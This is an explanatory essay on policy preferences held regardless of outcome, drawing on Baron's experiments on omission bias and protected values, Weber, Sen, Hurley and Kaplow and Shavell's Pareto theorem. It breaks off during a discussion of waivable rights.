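# Can human values guide whole societies, and should they be improved before powerful technology is deployed?

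## What does it mean to prefer a policy regardless of its outcome?

An outcome-independent policy preference is support for or opposition to a public policy that a person would maintain even if acting on it led to the same or worse results than the alternative. Opposition to cloning, drug use or certain vaccines is often partly of this kind. Psychologists have tried to measure such preferences. Economists and philosophers disagree about how much weight a government should give them, since its decisions may affect millions of people or generations not yet born. A related debate is whether societies should deliberately try to improve people's values, and whether they should do so before a powerful technology makes existing values hard to change.

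Suppose a parliament is debating a bill that would let clinics create children by cloning. Ana and Tom, both members, vote against it. Ana expects many of the children to be born sick and thinks the bill would do more harm than good. Tom thinks that nobody should make a person in that way. Listening to the debate, you might not be able to tell them apart, because Tom will probably talk about sick children too. The psychologist Jonathan Baron, in *Value Analysis of Political Behavior*, notes that convictions like Tom's usually come bundled with a belief that they also lead to better consequences, a habit known as "belief overkill". Cloning is one of his examples. Opponents give reasons about consequences, and Baron thinks all of those reasons could disappear in time without reducing the opposition. (That is a prediction, not a survey result.)

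A thought experiment shows how the two members differ. Suppose cloned children turn out exactly as healthy and happy as other children, and nobody else is any worse off. Ana no longer has an objection, so she should not care how the vote goes. Tom still votes no. Now suppose the bill also allows couples who would have passed on a fatal disease to have healthy children. Ana switches to yes. If Tom still votes no, his preference is outcome-independent.

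For the test to work, Tom must accept the supposition and stop imagining sick children. His distress if the bill passes is also an outcome, because it happens to a person. Baron discusses a similar case, a rotavirus vaccine that prevents a serious disease but has serious side effects. Some citizens dislike it because it puts some people at risk to help others. Baron divides their opposition into an opinion about what should be done, which he leaves out of the cost-benefit analysis, and a goal they care about, which a utilitarian has to count. A fair version of the test therefore counts Tom's distress among the bill's harms and makes the benefits large enough to outweigh it.

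A policy is a general course of action or rule that a society adopts, such as a ban, a tax or a vaccination programme. An outcome is what happens to people, and to anything else that matters, as a result of a policy. A value is a standard by which someone judges things better or worse. Baron (1996), in *Norm-endorsement utilitarianism and the nature of utility*, uses "value" more narrowly, for a standard by which people evaluate outcomes, and he takes a conflict between someone's choices and their values as evidence that the choices are wrong. This approach suits decision analysis, but it excludes Tom's standard from the start, because his standard applies to what clinics do, whatever the outcome. The wider definition at least counts his standard as a value.

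Real people also fall between Ana and Tom. Baron describes an experiment in which he and Ilana Ritov asked people to imagine a flu epidemic that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that would prevent the flu but kill some children. They asked for the highest death rate among vaccinated children at which people would still vaccinate their own child. Judged by deaths alone, any rate under 10 is worth accepting. Most people answered well below 9, and those who showed this reluctance averaged about 5. Someone who answers 5 would refuse a vaccine that kills 6 and prevents 10 flu deaths, but would accept one that kills 4. In effect, this person counts a death from the vaccine as about two deaths from flu, so a large enough benefit would still change their mind. No benefit would change Tom's, if he means what he says, and surveys of "protected values" look for people who say the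 same.

### Baron's four kinds of goal

Baron sorts people's political goals by whether each goal depends on what other people want, and whether it concerns the person's own behaviour or what others voluntarily do.

| | For your own behaviour | For others' voluntary behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Depends on others' goals** | Altruistic | Moral |
| **Independent of others' goals** | Self-interested | Moralistic |

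Self-interested goals need no explanation. You have an altruistic goal when you adopt someone else's goal as your own. In Baron's example, a person who hates Berlioz gives a Berlioz recording to a friend who likes his music. You have a moral goal when you want other people to act so that everyone's goals are better served, for instance by using less water in a drought. You have a moralistic goal when you want others to behave in a certain way whether or not it serves anything they want. Tom's goal is moralistic because it doesn't depend on what the couples at the clinic are hoping for.

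The moralistic kind fits this subject best, partly because a single vote hardly affects the voter's own life, so people can vote on principle more freely than they could shop on principle. Baron argues that voting can be rational for someone with strong moralistic goals, and that these are often the strongest goals a voter has. He also reports that some people want to impose their values on others even when they agree that the consequences are worse and that the others reject those values, a position close to Tom's in the thought experiment.

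Baron's category of moralistic values does not exactly match preferences held regardless of outcome, though. A voter might want foreign governments to adopt policies that enrich the voter's own compatriots, at any cost to everybody else. Baron counts this as moralistic because it ignores the goals of people outside the favoured group, yet the voter would drop the policy if it stopped making compatriots richer. Both distinctions are worth keeping, since Baron's category concerns whose goals count and the test for outcome-independence concerns whether results count.

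Baron's labels are also moral judgments. He assumes utilitarianism, on which the right decision is the one with the best consequences overall for everyone, and he says openly that his "moral" goals are moral only in that sense. A follower of Kant who wants officials never to lie, whatever the public might gain from a lie, therefore falls in the same cell of the table as someone who wants to impose a taste in clothes. In the earlier article Baron defends this by imagining a society that has no morality and is about to draw up its first list of right and wrong. Saying "X is wrong" without a reason would persuade nobody there, but "X causes suffering" would give a reason to everyone who cares about other people. This is a good argument against Tom's simply asserting his view to people who do not share it. It is a weaker argument that Tom is mistaken, because the exercise discards every standard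 of conduct at the start and leaves only wishes about how things turn out to reason from. Baron presents his conclusion as conditional on thinking about morality in this way, and someone who starts from different assumptions need not reach it.

### Weber's two ethics

The divide is much older than this research. The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic statement of it in *Politics as a Vocation*, a 1919 lecture to students in Munich. A person who follows what Weber called an ethic of conviction does what is right, leaves the results to God, and blames bad results on the world or on other people's stupidity. Weber's example is a committed syndicalist, a revolutionary trade unionist who would be unmoved by proof that his action will strengthen his enemies and deepen the oppression of his own class. A person who follows an ethic of responsibility has to answer for the foreseeable results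 of an action and allow in advance for people's usual flaws.

Tom resembles the syndicalist, but Weber was asking how a politician should take responsibility for his own acts, while Tom's preference is about what a whole country may permit. Weber also didn't think a serious politician could live by either ethic alone. He admired the person who feels the weight of consequences but at some point refuses to go further. Such a person would judge most bills as Ana does and one or two as Tom does, and many voters probably do the same.

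### When the process counts as part of the result

Whether someone prefers a policy regardless of its outcome depends on what counts as part of the outcome. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1997) argued that people's preferences can depend on the process of choice, including who chooses, and that a theory of people as maximisers can make room for this. Sen calls the end state alone the culmination outcome, and the end state together with how it came about the comprehensive outcome. For example, an honest election and a rigged one may put the same candidate in office, but most people would still prefer the honest one.

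Sen later found the same contrast in the Bhagavad Gita, the Sanskrit poem in which the warrior Arjuna hesitates to fight his own relatives and the god Krishna tells him to do his duty. On Sen's reading, Arjuna is reasoning about comprehensive outcomes, which include both the deaths and the fact that he will have killed these people himself. Krishna holds that duty excludes such considerations.

Sen's idea is attractive, but it creates a problem for the test. We can write each possible result as a pair (*p*, *s*), where *p* is the policy, either L for licensing cloning or B for banning it, and *s* is how everybody's life goes afterwards. Ana ranks the pairs by *s* alone. Tom ranks every pair with B above every pair with L, and uses *s* only to break ties. As long as Tom can rank the possible values of *s*, his ranking of the pairs is complete and consistent, so an economist can describe him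 as pursuing the outcome he likes best. Almost any policy preference can be written this way. But the thought experiment then no longer works, because nobody can change the policy while holding the outcome equal if (L, *s*) and (B, *s*) count as different outcomes. Baron's own scheme is open to the same problem, since he treats the behaviour of others as a kind of consequence.

Moral philosophers call the general move "consequentializing", after consequentialism, the view that outcomes alone determine which acts, rules or policies are right. A standard example is the rule that you must not commit one murder even to prevent three. Three murders are worse than one on an impartial ranking. But if each person has their own ranking, in which a murder they commit is worse than three by other people, the rule becomes an instruction to bring about the best outcome by that ranking. If every moral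 theory can be converted in this way, then we are all consequentialists and Tom's position was never distinct from Ana's.

The philosopher Paul Hurley, in *Against The Tyranny of Outcomes*, thinks this confuses two meanings of "bringing about". Anyone who tells the truth out of respect brings it about that somebody has told the truth out of respect, but only in the trivial sense that applies to every successful act. It does not follow that they spoke in order to make such an event happen, or because the event was valuable. Hurley finds a similar confusion in the platitude that it is always right to do what is best. Nearly everyone accepts that one should do the best *action*, but the claim that one should do whatever brings about the best *outcome* is much more contentious, and it appeals to people because it sounds like the platitude.

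Hurley then argues that the conversion fails even on its own terms. He borrows a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a vicious gangster who pays for his coffee only because it suits him. A decent customer also pays, but Hurley reads Aristotle and Kant as drawing a basic distinction between doing the right thing and acting rightly, and the gangster does only the first. A ranking of outcomes that ignores people's reasons misses this distinction, so it doesn't reproduce either theory. If the consequentializer builds the reasons into the ranking, the verdicts match, but the ranking adds nothing of its own, because the "best outcome" is now whatever results from acting on the reasons that Kant or Aristotle recommended.

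That emptiness is what matters for policy. Tom's ranking puts B above L because he thinks cloning is wrong, so it records his judgement without justifying it. Hurley makes a similar complaint about tort law, which lets people sue those who have injured them. Many legal scholars explain tort law by its results, with damages working as prices that encourage socially useful behaviour. Hurley objects that the claimant's case rests on the defendant having wronged her, and that an account in which "wrong" means "worth discouraging" no longer describes the practice. He may be too quick to dismiss what such accounts can explain, but the disagreement is plainly real, and restating one side's view in the other's terms does not resolve it.

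In his review *Paul Hurley, Against the Tyranny of Outcomes*, David Cummiskey (2026) finds Hurley's book convincing against the consequentializers but much less so against consequentialism as a whole. He objects that Hurley starts from the conviction that consequentialism is unacceptable, and later assumes, without showing it, that consequentialists act on the wrong kind of reasons. These objections seem fair, but they do not support the redescription, because someone can think that only outcomes matter and still admit that Tom disagrees.

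### A narrower meaning of "outcome"

The remedy is to define "outcome" narrowly, as what happens to people, and to anything else that matters, as a result of the policy. This definition excludes the fact that a society adopted the policy and which cause produced a given harm. In the notation above, the outcome is *s*, not the pair. Anyone can still use Sen's vocabulary, but Tom is distinctive because his ranking depends on *p* even when *s* stays fixed. *s* still includes the effects of the process itself, such as the fear or distrust that a rigged election causes among citizens.

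Baron applies this to survey design. He suggests that survey designers asking about a vaccine list the deaths and illnesses without saying which come from the disease and which from the vaccine. When they ask about environmental damage, they should not say whether people or nature caused it. If a respondent's answer changes once that information is restored, the respondent was judging something other than the outcome in the narrow sense.

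Some people will object that a child killed by a vaccine has suffered something worse than a child killed by flu, and that the narrow definition leaves this out. Baron answers from the child's point of view. A child who understood the situation would want the lower chance of dying, whatever its source. That seems persuasive about vaccines. It is less persuasive about slavery, because being in another person's power is part of what the victim experiences, so *s* has to include it. The boundary therefore needs judgement in places, and falling outside it does not make a preference bad.

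When someone is following a rule, the test must also apply to the whole rule. Someone may refuse to break a rule against killing noncombatants, even when breaking it looks best, because they think the rule has better results than case-by-case judgement would. That person is on Ana's side, and we can find this out by asking them about the results of the rule as a whole.

Preferences like Tom's raise two separate questions that people often confuse. One is whether such preferences, even added up across a population, give a large society enough information to decide what to do. The other is whether anybody should try to change them. A government could decline to settle the cloning bill by its citizens' convictions and still leave those convictions alone. And someone who is happy to let convictions decide has, if anything, more reason to care whether they are good ones. Baron moves fairly quickly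 from one question to the other, arguing that moralistic goals can frustrate what other people want, that many of them rest partly on false beliefs, and that there is therefore reason to reduce them through reflection. But correcting a false belief about sick children would not change Tom's preference. Saying that his values need improving requires a standard for better and worse values, which the thought experiment does not provide.

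## How common are such preferences, and how firm are they?

Tom is an invented character. An ordinary opinion poll does little to identify real people like him, because someone who expects bad results and someone who would object whatever the results give the same answer. Psychologists instead tell participants what each option would lead to, or ask them to judge the results themselves, and then look for people who still choose the option with the worse results.

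### Choosing the worse result

In *Nonconsequentialist decisions*, Baron (1994) collected experiments of this kind, many of them his own, and described five patterns. People prefer a harmful omission to a less harmful act. They keep the status quo even when they would otherwise judge the alternative to be better. When they award compensation, they consider the cause of the injury as well as its severity. They set penalties without considering whether the penalties will deter anyone. And they vote against compulsory reforms that they believe would do good.

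The vaccine experiment in the previous section is a standard example of what psychologists call omission bias, the preference for a harmful omission to a less harmful act. Even a few deaths per 10,000 add up across a whole society. Suppose a disease would kill 10 in every 10,000 of a country's 10 million children, and a vaccine would prevent the disease but kill 5 in every 10,000. Refusing the vaccine would result in 10,000 deaths instead of 5,000. The reluctant participants set an average limit of about 5 vaccine deaths per 10,000, and anyone with a lower limit would have refused this vaccine. Baron reports the same reluctance when participants imagined themselves as policy makers deciding for large numbers of children. Some explained that they would be responsible for deaths from the vaccine, but less so, or not at all, for deaths from failing to vaccinate. He also cites two studies linking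 the bias to mothers' resistance to the real vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis.

Many people do not share the bias. In another experiment, participants read about John, a tennis player whose opponent is allergic to cayenne pepper. John wants the opponent to eat a salad dressing that contains it. In one ending, John recommends the dressing. In the other, the opponent orders it just before John can recommend it, and John says nothing. Ten of the 33 participants thought John behaved worse when he recommended the dressing, and nobody thought his silence was worse. Baron says that in all the research he describes, many or most participants did not show the bias being studied.

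The evidence on the status quo is harder to interpret. People typically demand more money to give up something they own than they would pay to get it, and experimenters have found a preference for the status quo even when keeping it requires action. But losing something may hurt more than never having had it, and that hurt is part of the outcome.

Compensation and penalties give clearer cases. Participants awarded more money to someone who went blind because a restaurant broke hygiene rules than to someone who went blind because of a mosquito. A third party paid the money, so the award punished nobody, and the victims did not know the cause of their injury. In another experiment, participants set the penalty for a drug company whose product had injured someone without clear negligence. In some cases, a higher penalty would push companies to make safer products. In others, it would drive the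 product off the market and leave only less safe ones. Most participants, including a group of judges, chose the same penalty either way. Ignorance may explain part of this, since many of the student participants said they had never heard the argument that deterrence is what justifies punishment, and some accepted it once they had.

The reform experiments most resemble the cloning debate, because participants judged the results themselves. Baron and Jurney described six compulsory reforms, including a 100% tax on gasoline to reduce global warming. In one study, 39% of participants would vote for the tax. Of those who would vote against it, 48% thought it would do more good than harm. If everyone who did not support the tax opposed it, about 29% of all participants would reject a policy they considered beneficial. Asked why, 85% of this group said the tax was unfair, 75% said it would harm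 some people, and 35% said it took away a choice that people should have.

That 29% probably overstates the number of people like Tom. The narrow definition of "outcome" covers what happens to people, including who gains and who loses. A voter could think that the tax does more good than harm in total and still dislike that people who depend on their cars bear most of the cost. Baron's model allows for this, since an overall judgment of results can include how benefits are distributed, but participants may have thought the question was only about total good and harm.

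Another experiment makes fairness a less likely explanation. Participants imagined ruling an island with equal numbers of bean growers and wheat growers, and decided whether to accept trade offers. Most declined any offer that lowered one group's income to raise the other's, even when the loss was a small fraction of the gain and fell on the richer group. Someone who wanted a more equal island would have accepted a small loss to the richer group. Baron concludes that participants were following a rule against harming some people to help others, though he adds that they might have thought a loss feels worse than an equal gain feels good.

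### Values that people say have no price

A protected value is one that a person says must not be traded for any amount of another value. Baron and Spranca studied such values in a 1997 article, and later researchers adapted their questions. Typically, respondents say whether an action, such as causing the extinction of a fish species, is acceptable if the benefits are great enough or unacceptable no matter how great they are.

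A protected value is not necessarily an outcome-independent preference. A person who gave forests infinite weight would still be judging outcomes, and would cut down one forest to save two. But Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, summarise earlier findings that people with a protected value for forests say they should not buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase would have no effect on the company or anyone else. These people also tend to say that destroying a large forest is no worse than destroying a small one, and they are less willing than others to destroy one forest to prevent the destruction of others. They seem to object more to the act of destroying forests than to the loss of trees, which makes their preferences similar to Tom's.

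Such values are common, judging by what people say. Leshner read 13 actions to 50 students in Philadelphia, and on average the students called 57% of the actions unacceptable however great the benefits. 28% of the students said this about eating tuna when fishing boats kill many dolphins, 50% about raising children's IQ through genetic engineering, and 90% about a manufacturer dumping trash in a local river.

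Scott et al. (2016), in *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, surveyed a broader sample of Americans online in 2013, matched to the US population on age, gender and income. Of those surveyed, 859 passed the attention checks. The survey included the statement that genetically engineering plants and animals "should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". The researchers dropped 56 people who agreed with this but also said they did not oppose the practice. Of the remaining 803, 64% were opposed, and 71% of those opponents agreed with the statement, so 46% of the people in the analysis were absolute opponents. When the same researchers asked about fishing methods that kill dolphins, 72% were absolutely opposed.

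Inbar, Scott and Rozin have since found even higher proportions in Europe. *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food in the United States* reports that 93.1% of opponents in France and 87.4% in Germany said they would want a ban whatever the risks and benefits.

Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, reanalysed the American data and argued that the supposed absolutists were thinking about harm after all. They calculated that perceived harm accounted for 30 times more of the variation in these people's moral judgments than disgust, which Scott's team had put at the centre of its explanation. They described the survey responses as "empty absolutism". Scott's team rejected the criticism, but in its own analysis of who supports legal restrictions on such food, perceived risk was a far stronger predictor than disgust.

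A correlation with perceived harm cannot settle this. Because of belief overkill, Tom probably expects children to get sick as much as Ana does. If you surveyed a thousand people like Tom and a thousand like Ana, opposition would go together with perceived harm in both groups. Gray and Schein's argument is more persuasive as a doubt about the survey question. To answer it, respondents who are convinced that modified food is dangerous must briefly suppose that the risks are minor, and some of them probably never do.

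People may find it easier to accept the supposition when it includes specific numbers. Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2019), in *Paying for Kidneys?*, asked 2,666 American residents about paying kidney donors, which is illegal in almost every country. Each respondent considered one scheme, which paid donors $30,000 or $100,000, in cash or in benefits such as tax credits. The money came from either a public agency or the patient. Respondents then chose between the scheme and the present system five times, each time supposing that the scheme would increase the number of transplants by a different amount.

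Fifty-seven percent of respondents supported payment even if it produced no extra transplants, and about 70% did if it would supply every kidney needed. However many transplants it would add, 46% supported payment and 21% opposed it, while about 18% switched from opposition to support once the gain was large enough. The remaining 15% or so fitted none of these patterns.

The 21% figure for steady opponents of payment is best read as an upper limit on opposition that does not depend on outcomes in this case. Some of these opponents may expect poor donors to suffer, an outcome that the researchers did not hold fixed. Respondents also worried about who would get the kidneys, which was the main reason support was about 15 percentage points lower when the patient paid than when a public agency did. The 46% who supported payment even without extra transplants should not be added to the 21% as evidence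 that two thirds of Americans ignore outcomes. These supporters may simply think that donors deserve the money, in which case extra transplants give them no reason to change sides.

It is also less than half the share of absolute opponents in the survey on modified food. The comparison is rough because the topics differ, but wording probably accounts for some of the gap. The phrase "no matter how great the benefits" encourages people to declare a principle, whereas a specific number of transplants makes them consider what would be lost by following it.

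### What happens when someone pushes back

Baron and Leshner wanted to know whether people who say "never" mean it. They suspected that many answer too quickly, as someone might agree that all apples are red before remembering the green ones. In four of their experiments, they tried to get people to reconsider, mostly by asking them to imagine a benefit that would justify the forbidden action.

The results were modest. In the interviews with the 50 students, participants could think of such a benefit for about half of their protected values, but they gave up only about 10% of the protected values. In an online version with a wider choice of answers, the overall share of protected values fell from 57% to 54%, which could be chance. The clearest effect came from an experiment with 63 people. Among participants who had to find counterexamples for half of the items, the share of protected values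 fell from 48% to 34% on those items and hardly changed on the others. Of the 51 protected values that the researchers challenged in this experiment, participants gave up 17. They kept 16 even though they had thought of a benefit that could justify the action, and they could think of no such benefit for the remaining 18.

Many of the benefits people thought of were the same kind of thing as the loss, such as saving several species by sacrificing one. Someone who accepts that trade has dropped the strict rule against the act, but may still refuse to trade a species for money.

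Making the harm small or unlikely worked better. Baron and Leshner asked 49 people to imagine being officials deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. Each case paired a benefit, such as halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries, with a possible harm, such as a fatal allergic reaction in one of every million people who eat the wheat. A response counted as a protected value if the participant said the wheat was acceptable only if it did no harm, or was unacceptable even then. The table gives the percentage of cases in which participants would approve the wheat when the benefit was certain.

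| Chance of the harm | No protected value | Protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

People who had ruled out any harm still approved the wheat in 43% of cases when the harm was very unlikely. They might have treated a one-in-ten-million chance as zero, so the researchers ran another experiment that also varied how many times the harm would occur, from 1 to 125. As the number rose, people with protected values became less willing to accept the harm, by about as much as everyone else, although people who hold such values usually say the amount makes no difference.

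Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held". This seems right about harms that people say they would never risk, but less clearly right about Tom, who doesn't treat cloning as a risk to be kept small. Participants in the wheat experiment could answer that the wheat was unacceptable even if it did no harm, which would have suited Tom. They chose that answer in only 4% of cases, far below the 46% of people in the national survey who were absolutely opposed to genetic engineering. The wheat study was small and used internet volunteers, but the contrast adds to the suspicion that many of the people the survey counted as absolutely opposed were really worried about danger.

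Arguments about danger and benefit, though, have done little to persuade absolute opponents. In a pilot study, Scott et al. had 355 online workers rate ten arguments for genetically modified food, including that it could prevent blindness and help to end hunger. Absolute opposition was 35% among those who answered the questions before seeing the arguments and 29% among those who answered afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance. Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2019), in *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, later reported that opposition responds specifically to moral counter-arguments. If that holds up, it fits people like Tom, who might listen to someone disputing that cloning is wrong but is not interested in evidence that it is safer.

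Elias and colleagues also tested whether the steady opponents in the kidney study would act on their view. They let respondents decide whether the researchers would donate to a foundation that supports wider payments to organ donors, and the decision could win or lose the respondents money. Most of the steady opponents stood by their view, but 21.4% agreed to the donation, compared with 42.9% of everybody else.

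How researchers present the options can affect people's judgments more than any argument. Bartels (2008), in *Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making*, asked 48 students to rate officials' decisions from 1 (strong disapproval) to 8 (strong approval). In one case, an epidemic will kill 600 children unless an official vaccinates them, but the vaccine will kill 480. One official compares the numbers and vaccinates. Another refuses because he or she does not want to kill any children with the vaccine, so all 600 die. Each student at first saw only one of the two decisions. Among students with a protected value on this issue, the average rating was 2.2 for vaccination and 3.6 for refusal.

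About two months later, 32 of the students returned and saw both decisions together. Those with the protected value now rated vaccination 5.2 and refusal 3.6. The same preference for acting appeared in all seven policy problems that Bartels used, with or without a protected value. Overall, students judged officials who did nothing slightly more harshly when a protected value was at stake. Bartels suggests that people who care most about not harming children or fish may also care most about how many survive.

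The numbers are tiny, since only about 18 students in the second session held the vaccine value. The result is also hard to reconcile with Baron's experiments, in which many people kept their omission bias even when they saw the act and the omission side by side. One possible reason is that Bartels's students were judging someone else's decision, while Baron's vaccine participants had to imagine causing the deaths themselves. If that is the explanation, it matters in politics. A minister comparing two programmes is in much the same position as the returning students, while a citizen who hears on the news that a government vaccine has killed children is in the position of the students who saw only one decision.

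### Mistake or moral view?

Baron explains all five of his patterns as useful rules that people apply too widely. He compares this to the mistake of a pupil who learns that the area of a parallelogram is its base times its height, without learning why, and then uses the formula on shapes it does not fit. Similarly, a parent whose child has just hit a younger brother tells the child not to hurt people, without listing exceptions. The rule usually works well, since harmful acts are usually more deliberate than harmful omissions. But it goes wrong when a parent or legislator applies it to a vaccine, where nobody intends harm either way. Baron thinks "an eye for an eye" had a similar history. It began as a limit on escalating feuds, and it does damage when a court uses it to punish a company that was not negligent.

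Pupils give up a wrong formula easily, but people are much more attached to moral rules. Baron attributes this to learning the rules from parents, teachers and clergy, and to gossip that helps enforce them. His account is plausible, but he admits that he has no direct evidence about how children acquire the rules, and there are competing evolutionary explanations. The counterexample experiments are a partial test, because people who hold a value only because they haven't thought about it should give it up once they do. In the experiment with the clearest results, people gave up about a third of the challenged values. The rest might be ingrained habits, or convictions that people kept after a fair challenge, and the experiments can't distinguish the two.

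The best evidence that such preferences are mistakes comes from decisions about vaccines. When Baron presented participants with a Golden Rule argument, which asks what you would want done if you were the person at risk, the omission bias largely disappeared. Most of those people seem to have corrected themselves by a standard they already held. In other cases a mistake is harder to prove, because participants often show a bias knowingly, with both cases in view, and defend it with a rule they believe in. Baron grants that nobody can then accuse them of breaking their own rules. To call them mistaken, he needs an outside standard, and he uses consequentialism, which a follower of Kant would reject.

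Psychologists have a related dispute about how to score moral dilemmas. In the best-known dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Researchers usually score diverting it as utilitarian and leaving it alone as deontological, meaning based on rules about conduct and not only on results. But a person who leaves it alone may have no rule in mind and simply prefer not to get involved. In 2017, Gawronski and colleagues tried to separate these motives by writing four versions of each dilemma. The versions varied in whether acting had better or worse results than not acting, and in whether a moral norm forbade or required acting. Someone who refuses to act in all four versions is responding to neither results nor norms.

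Baron and Goodwin (2020), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, object that the versions do not match. In one dilemma, a surgeon could kill a patient to harvest organs for several others. In the reversed version, a surgeon could stop a colleague from doing so. The norm against killing a patient is much stronger than any norm requiring you to stop someone else, so people may do nothing in both versions without having a general dislike of action. Stopping a colleague also has other consequences, such as undermining whoever is in charge. Baron and Goodwin present evidence that participants often disagreed with the experimenters about which option had better results and which followed a norm.

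Their criticism of the test is convincing, but their definition of "deontological" is less helpful here. It covers anything that systematically opposes utilitarian choices, including a bias towards inaction. This makes sense if the aim is to find out why outcomes are worse than they could be, since 5,000 children die whether their parents acted on principle or froze. But a government deciding how far to respect public opinion has reason to treat a conviction differently from a reluctance to get involved, which it can't do with a score that combines the two.

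Baron thinks psychologists should use findings like these to criticize particular arguments as biased, not political positions or the people who hold them. For example, someone might oppose a free-trade agreement because they think it is wrong to take jobs from some workers so that others can keep theirs. In Baron's view, that argument may rely on the same do-no-harm rule that leads to errors in simple laboratory cases, but the agreement could still be bad for other reasons.

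## Can honouring such preferences leave everyone worse off?

Economists often begin with the Pareto principle, a less demanding standard than Baron's consequentialism. Under it, one option is better than another if it leaves everyone better off. Applying the principle doesn't require adding up gains and losses or deciding whose losses matter most, so many people who reject consequentialism could accept it. If honouring a preference like Tom's can violate even this principle, critics have an objection he may find harder to dismiss.

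Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, claim that it can. Their criticism extends beyond bans on cloning to every method of ranking policies that gives some weight to anything besides people's welfare, such as whether a punishment fits the crime. Economists call the view that only welfare should count "welfarism". It is broader than utilitarianism, because a welfarist may also care how welfare is distributed.

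### The proof

The theorem is about rules that give a score to each complete description of a society. Suppose that a rule's scores depend on something besides how well off people are. Suppose also that the rule is continuous in some good that everyone wants, which means that a small enough change in the amount of the good changes the score as little as you like. Then the rule must sometimes score one situation above another that everyone prefers to it. The proof has four steps.

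1. Because the score depends on something besides welfare, there are two situations, *x* and *y*, in which each person is equally well off but *x* has the higher score. Call the difference *d*.
2. Give everyone in *y* a little more of the good. Everyone is now better off than in *x*.
3. Make the extra amount so small that it adds less than *d* to the score of *y*. Continuity guarantees that such an amount exists.
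4. *x* still has the higher score, although everyone is worse off in *x*.

Kaplow and Shavell (2000), in *Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle*, give a legal example of this. Under a regime they call Fair, wrongdoers must compensate their victims. Under Unfair, wrongdoers pay higher fines instead and victims receive social insurance, so everyone is exactly as well off as under Fair. Someone who values compensation for its own sake ranks Fair higher. Suppose Unfair then becomes slightly cheaper to run, and each citizen gets a penny from the savings. Unless that person thinks a penny each outweighs the whole difference in justice, they will still choose Fair, which leaves everyone a penny worse off than Unfair would.

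The table illustrates this with invented numbers. Policies A and B each give two people 10 units of welfare, and an evaluator adds 3 points to A for its own sake.

| Policy | First person | Second person | Added points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 3 | 23 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Improved B | 11 | 11 | 0 | 22 |

A beats the improved B by 23 to 22, although both people would be better off under B. But B overtakes A once each person gains more than 1.5 units, or more than 0.0000003 units in a country of 10 million people. However large the population, this evaluator never gives up more than 3 units of welfare in total (assuming that welfare can be measured and added up). Tom's ranking has no such limit, so he would still rank the ban higher even if licensing made everyone's life ten times better.

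Kaplow and Shavell also have a shorter argument that does not depend on continuity. If all drivers are equally likely to cause an accident or be hurt in one, and all face the same costs, then a liability rule that produces more total welfare than another must also produce more for each driver. Choosing the other rule because it is fairer would therefore leave every driver worse off. Real drivers differ, but Kaplow and Shavell point out that people applying the Golden Rule and similar tests are supposed to reason as if everyone were in the same position.

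People do make choices like this in experiments. Baron (1996), in *Do no harm*, describes a study of a vaccine that would greatly reduce deaths in one of two equally large groups and slightly increase them in the other. Nobody could find out which group they were in. If, to use invented figures, the vaccine cut the risk of death from 10 to 2 in 10,000 for one group and raised it from 10 to 12 for the other, someone who didn't know their group would face an average risk of 7 with the vaccine and 10 without it. Everyone would therefore have reason to want it, yet many participants would not recommend it. They liked the vaccine better when it helped both groups equally, although the overall improvement was the same. Following their preference would worsen everyone's prospects but not everyone's actual result, since the vaccine would kill some people who would otherwise have lived. A defender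 of these participants could insist on judging by results.

### The prude and the lewd

In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) had already derived a similar conflict from a right so small that few people would deny it. In his example, a prude and a lewd person have one copy of a risqué book between them. The prude doesn't want to read it, but would find it even worse if the lewd person enjoyed it. The lewd person would like to read it, but would rather see the prude suffer through it.

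| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prude** | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it | The lewd person reads it |
| **Lewd person** | The prude reads it | The lewd person reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose that each person has the right to decide whether to read the book. The lewd person would rather read it than leave it unread, so the lewd person reading it ranks above nobody reading it. The prude would rather leave it unread, so nobody reading it ranks above the prude reading it. But both prefer the prude reading it to the lewd person reading it, so by the Pareto principle the prude reading it ranks above the lewd person reading it. The ranking is circular, so whichever result a society picks, another ranks above it. If the society lets each person decide, the lewd person reads the book, although both would prefer that the prude read it.

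The conflict arises only because each person may decide one private matter regardless of what the other wants. It does not depend on adding points to anything or on continuity.

### Which principle should give way?

Sen thought that the Pareto principle should give way, at least sometimes, for reasons the law professor Howard Chang discusses in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000). Sen granted that there is "something very central" in the idea that a community cannot reject what all its members want. But in this case the two people agree only because each cares more about the other's reading than about their own.

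Another of Sen's examples, which Chang also describes, bears on the first step of Kaplow and Shavell's proof. A government could help a poor person by taxing a rich one or by letting the poor person enjoy torturing the rich one. Suppose each person's welfare would be the same under either policy. A welfarist has to rank the policies equally, but most people would rank the tax higher. If their ranking is continuous, the rest of the proof shows that they must still prefer the tax when the torture comes with an extra penny for each person, even though both people would then be better off with the torture. Someone who shares Sen's view would see this as a good reason to break the Pareto principle rather than to rank the two original policies equally.

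Kaplow and Shavell draw the opposite lesson, that fairness should have no weight of its own. Their proof can't settle this, because it shows that two commitments conflict but not which one is wrong. It also guarantees only a tiny loss. Someone who cares about compensating victims might not mind giving up a penny for it. Tom's position is more awkward because his ranking would justify a loss of any size.

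### Letting people waive their rights

Chang thinks nobody has to choose between fairness and the Pareto principle. He starts from the philosopher Allan Gibbard's proposal that people should be able to give up the kind of right Sen described. The prude and the lewd person could then agree that only the prude will read the book. Sen objected that this proposal always puts what people want for each other above liberty when the two conflict, and that the prude might take the book and never read it. Chang answers that each person is following their own priorities, and that a bargain can be desirable even if it is hard to enforce.

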